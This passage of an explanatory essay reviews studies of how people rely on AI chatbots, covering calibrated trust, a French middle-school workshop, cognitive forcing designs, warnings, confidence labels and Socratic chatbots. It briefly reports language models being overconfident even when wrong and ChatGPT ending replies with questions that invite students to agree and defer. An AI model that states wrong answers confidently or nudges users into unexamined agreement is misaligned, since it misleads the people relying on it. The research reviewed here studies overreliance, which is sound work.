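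The argument from practice doesn't depend on AI making errors, and a more accurate chatbot gives students more reason to copy. But the argument applies only to skills a person needs. A pharmacist with no plans to write software loses little by accepting code that works, while a computer science student who does the same may not learn the skills she came to university for.

Better accuracy removes one of the insurance customer's worries, that the system might overestimate her risk. Her other worries remain, and she could end up worse off, since an insurer with perfect predictions would know exactly whom to charge more. Good average accuracy can also hide poor results for some groups. Paaßen and colleagues observe that when a system is racially biased, white people can use it without noticing how much they trust it, while others keep running into its failures.

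Paaßen and colleagues raise an objection to their own view, that healthy distrust may stop people from using AI that would benefit them. The objection is stronger when the AI is more accurate, because people then lose more by waiting. The researchers reply that discrimination, data theft and surveillance in earlier uses of AI justify some delay, because people need time to understand a new use and decide whether they want it. That's a reasonable answer for an insurer's scoring system or a school's new software, but it's much less convincing for someone who only wants to convert a recipe from cups to grams.

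### Be sceptical or be calibrated?

Advice to be sceptical suits a person who accepts nearly everything from an unreliable tool. It would have made the people judging used cars worse off, unless it also made them better at choosing what to doubt. The advice calls only for more doubt and gives no guidance on how much is enough.

Being calibrated means trusting a tool as far as its record justifies, which can require trusting it more. This is closer to what researchers call appropriate reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that people rely on AI appropriately only if they use its advice when it helps and do without it when it doesn't.

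People rarely know how accurate a chatbot has been. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* points out that they usually ask chatbots about things they don't know, and that they may not find out for a long time whether financial, dietary or career advice was good. The test scores that companies publish are of limited help because they are averages over questions that may be very different from the user's. People can get a better idea by occasionally asking a chatbot about subjects they know well, although it may be less reliable on others.

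People can also take the advice to match their trust to a source's reliability too literally. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and a user who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones is right 60% of the time on her own. If she matches its record by accepting four answers in five and using her own judgement for the fifth, she will be right 76% of the time, compared with 80% if she accepts every answer. She can decide whether to use a source from its overall reliability, but to know which answers to reject she also needs some evidence about each one.

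As an alternative to both trust and distrust, Mayo recommends that people pause before accepting or rejecting each claim and make accuracy their goal. Paaßen and colleagues cite evidence that reminding people of accuracy can help them deal with misinformation, but Mayo notes that the benefit depends on what they already know. People who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may pause and still have no basis for judging the answer. Sources can provide one. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which sources made people more likely to rely on right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, whereas explanations raised their trust in both.

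For an adult who wants a correct answer, calibration is the better advice, with extra checks when the question is hard or a mistake would have serious consequences. Calibration doesn't address the argument from interests, because the insurance customer can know exactly how accurate the scores are and still object to them. It can also mislead learners. A well-calibrated student knows that a current chatbot almost never gets a speed problem wrong, and may reasonably conclude that she can copy the answer. Telling her to be sceptical won't necessarily help, since she could reject the answer and still not do the sum. If her teacher wants her to learn to solve such problems, he should ask her to try this one before she looks at the chatbot's answer.

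## Can useful doubt be taught or built into the tool?

A two-hour workshop made French pupils more willing to question a chatbot, and may have made them slightly better at choosing what to question. Designers have also tried to build doubt into the tools, using forced pauses, warnings, confidence labels and chatbots that reply only with questions. Some of these designs made people accept fewer wrong answers, but often fewer right ones too. Users found the most demanding designs frustrating.

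### A workshop for French pupils

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested the workshop at a French middle school, using science problems from the earlier study of 63 pupils. The workshop explained how a language model produces text and why a fluent answer can be incomplete or wrong. Pupils then practised in small groups on tasks unrelated to the science problems. They predicted whether a given prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

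Two days later, the pupils did six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt that they could use or replace. Nobody told them that half of these prompts left out important information. The final sample was 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15, of whom 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not.

If using a good prompt counts as a correct acceptance and using a poor one as a mistaken acceptance, the signal detection formulas give these results:

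| Group | Accepted good prompts | Accepted poor prompts | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No workshop | 79.2% | 66.7% | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| Workshop | 74.4% | 51.5% | 0.62 | −0.35 |

Workshop pupils seem to have been better at telling good prompts from poor ones, and also less inclined to accept either kind. But the gain in discernment could be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues tested whether the workshop reduced acceptance of poor prompts more than acceptance of good ones, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.228). They also calculated each pupil's d′, a measure of discernment, which averaged 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it. That difference was not significant either (p = 0.150). The individual scores are very noisy because each pupil saw only three prompts of each kind. The prompt data alone therefore can't rule out that pupils just became warier of everything.

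Clerc and colleagues found no difference between the groups in response bias, the general lean towards accepting or rejecting (p = 0.746). They measured bias with β, which equals e raised to the power of d′ × c, so a rise in discernment (d′) can hide a change in lean (c). The group rates in the table give a β of 0.79 without the workshop and 0.81 with it, even though c changed. The null result therefore doesn't show that pupils' lean stayed the same.

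The evidence on how pupils judged the chatbot's answers is stronger. After using a suggested prompt, pupils judged whether the answer was correct. Both groups distinguished between answers to good prompts and answers to poor ones, but workshop pupils did so more sharply (an interaction odds ratio of 2.52, p = 0.012). This suggests better discernment, but the analysis covers only prompts that pupils had accepted. Workshop pupils had already rejected more of the poor ones, so the two groups were not judging quite the same set of answers.

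The largest difference was in follow-up questions. After using a poor prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Workshop pupils who did this more often also scored about 5 points higher out of 20 on their final answers. Follow-up questions showed no such benefit among the other pupils, perhaps because those pupils didn't know what to ask.

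Pupils without the workshop scored 4.29 points lower on problems where they had replaced a good prompt than on those where they had used it. Workshop pupils scored 1.61 points higher when they replaced one, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.009). This suggests that doubt does less harm when people know how to improve on what they reject. But the 40 pupils without the workshop saw 120 good prompts and rejected only about 25 of them, so the 4.29-point estimate is uncertain.

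Workshop pupils' final answers were slightly better overall, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3 (p = 0.040). The pupils wrote these answers with the chatbot's help, so the scores don't show that they learned more science.

The study is also weaker than a randomised experiment because the school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in ability from the start. Another 27 workshop pupils missed the science session. If they were less keen than their classmates, their absence would make the workshop seem more effective than it was. The other classes had no alternative lesson, so workshop pupils may partly have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. The analysis treats pupils as independent although classmates share teachers and lessons, so the p-values are probably too small.

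Pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and metacognition did not robustly predict what they did, and the correlations with final scores were practically zero (0.01 and 0.04). A teacher who wants to know whether a workshop has worked would therefore learn more from watching pupils use a chatbot than from asking about their attitudes.

The workshop also dealt mostly with vague or incomplete answers. Clerc and colleagues say checking facts against outside sources was beyond its scope, and they did not measure how often pupils accepted false statements. They cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which, according to its title, a short AI literacy intervention "does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations". Pupils may notice more easily that an answer is incomplete than that it is false.

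### Making people think before they accept an answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they can accept its suggestions. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they first had to choose an ingredient themselves, wait 30 seconds or click a button, depending on the design.

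When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% of the time with forcing. Forcing raised their accuracy on these questions from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI scored 49%, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

Accuracy across all the questions was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). These figures imply that people followed about 67% of the AI's right suggestions with forcing and 72% without it. Because three quarters of the suggestions were right, this small loss cancelled out most of the gain on questions where the AI was wrong. The implied rates give a d′ of about 0.5 with forcing and 0.2 without it, so people became better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones as well as less accepting overall.

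People tolerated the forcing designs fairly well. They rated them as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but didn't find the task harder and were about as willing to use the system often. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking, a trait called need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, people high in this trait found the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. Among the others, the rates were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

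A newer experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), applied forcing to a language model's plans. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts by GPT-4o for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which the draft repeated. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a second had to say what would happen if a key step failed, and a third did both. A control group just clicked "Proceed".

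The abstract says that the exercise on assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. People who did it missed significantly fewer errors than those who did the what-if exercise, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. The assumptions exercise may therefore have helped, or the what-if exercise may have done harm. No exercise made people significantly more or less likely to reject good drafts.

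A second analysis, which allows for differences between people and tasks, seems to reverse the result. It gives people who did the exercise on assumptions lower odds of judging the AI's work correctly than the control group (an odds ratio of 0.45). But it also shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, while the raw results show them doing worse. The codes for right and wrong judgements may have been swapped, in which case the analysis would favour the exercise on assumptions.

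The exercises did not noticeably increase people's overall workload. People who did both exercises rated them more helpful than people who did only one did, although there was no evidence that doing both worked better. Designers who rely on users' ratings might therefore choose the wrong exercise.

Users are less patient with constraints on every message. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) asked 24 people to write short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot, with six deliberately awkward ones and with no AI. One of the awkward chatbots made people draft their own response before it replied. Others required long prompts, hid the answer after 15 seconds or showed it only while people held down four keys.

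All six designs increased workload and frustration, and on average people took longer with each than when writing alone. Drafting a response first caused the smallest increase in frustration, but it didn't significantly improve people's memory of what they had written. Some people got around the constraints. One met the minimum prompt length by adding strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier text. Chen and Gero did not plant any wrong answers, so their study can't show whether these designs help people catch errors.

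They also describe an experiment by Zhi and colleagues in which people who started a task alone, before getting help from a language model, could think more critically if they had enough time. Requiring people to start alone may therefore suit homework better than a job with a daily quota.

The people who accept AI output most readily may also be the least willing to tolerate such rules. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers, describes one who copied AI output word for word when nothing prevented it and refused to work with the added obstacles. One person is very little evidence, but such refusal is a practical problem because people can usually switch to a chatbot without these obstacles.

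### Warnings and signs of uncertainty

A warning requires much less of users. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The advice came in one of four forms: unchanged, with a warning to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or as guidance that did not state the answer.

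The three altered forms tended to make people follow both bad and good advice less often. Only the warning made people better at deciding when to follow the advice, and only on the logic questions. Withholding the answer made people better at sticking with their own judgement when they should, but they took much longer. Highlighting uncertain words had the least effect on what people did and worsened their impressions of the advice.

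The warning worked better here than among the medical students mentioned earlier, who followed ChatGPT about as often with a warning as without one. Bo and colleagues had everyone answer first, so people who took the warning seriously had their own answer to fall back on. A warning may help less when someone asks a chatbot before thinking about the question.

Villavicencio and colleagues also tested highlighting in their experiment with medical questions. The table shows how often people agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong.

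| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 | −0.49 |
| One uncertainty score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 | −0.43 |
| Diagram of arguments | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 | −0.48 |
| Uncertain words shaded | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 | −0.69 |

Shading uncertain words made people agree with the AI more, although a designer would want a warning to reduce agreement. One possible reason is that language models are often overconfident even when they are wrong. If most of a wrong answer has little or no shading, readers may assume it is safe. The displays did not differ significantly in how well people separated right answers from wrong ones, and none improved their accuracy.

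Simple confidence labels have very small effects. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. The answer was right or wrong, and most people also saw a sign of high or low confidence. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which makes its own chatbot.

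People rated the answers' accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 with a high-confidence sign and 3.62 with a low-confidence one. The effect did not differ detectably between right and wrong answers, which is unsurprising because the researchers put both kinds of sign on both kinds of answer, so the signs didn't indicate which answers were right. A label that was usually correct could help, but people reacted so weakly that even a perfect label of this kind would barely change how accurate they think an answer is. Warren and colleagues measured only people's opinions, not whether anyone would have followed the advice.

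In interviews, eight AI users all said they wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "confident" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from its source. Confidence labels are meant to guide checking, but one user thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

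### Chatbots that ask questions

Another option is to build tools that help people reason towards their own solution. Tankelevitch and colleagues distinguish these from tools that supply a solution for people to check. The tutor in the Turkish mathematics experiment, which gave hints instead of answers, was partly of the first kind.

One of Chen and Gero's six chatbots replied only with questions. People later recalled 78% of what they had written with it, compared with 38% for the ordinary chatbot and 88% for writing alone. Writing with it took almost twice as long as writing with the ordinary chatbot. One person found that its questions gave her useful directions for thinking. Another, who already knew what to argue and wanted supporting information, found them frustrating. Because a chatbot like this gives no answers, people can't copy wrong ones from it, but it suits people who want to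 develop their own ideas better than people who need a fact.

Zahra, He and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Thinking with Generative AI*, tried a less strict version in a small, semester-long pilot. In spring 2025, 14 American undergraduates on a statistics course used ChatGPT as a "thinking partner". They had to think about a problem alone, discuss it with ChatGPT and then report how their thinking had changed. The instructors set ChatGPT up to respond in a Socratic style, and part of each assignment's mark depended on how well students used it.

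By the end, students rated themselves higher on all eight questions about statistics, on two about using AI tools and on most measures of AI literacy. Their scores on the Watson–Glaser test of critical thinking did not change significantly. Their average percentile fell from 44 to 37 for drawing conclusions, stayed at 36 for evaluating arguments and rose from 33 to 37 for recognising assumptions. With so few students, only a large change would have shown up clearly. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the self-reported progress came from ChatGPT rather than from taking a statistics course.

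Zahra and colleagues did not measure whether students accepted wrong or right answers more or less often, but the chat logs show how students used ChatGPT. A few pasted in the assignment's question and let ChatGPT answer it, and some used it to explore ideas. Most wrote their own answers and asked ChatGPT to check them, as some of Shen and Tamkin's programmers did with their code. These students had done some thinking first, as the course required, but they still left the final judgement to the AI.

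ChatGPT's replies may have encouraged this. They often ended with a yes-or-no question such as "Does that make sense?", and students often said yes and moved on to the next problem.
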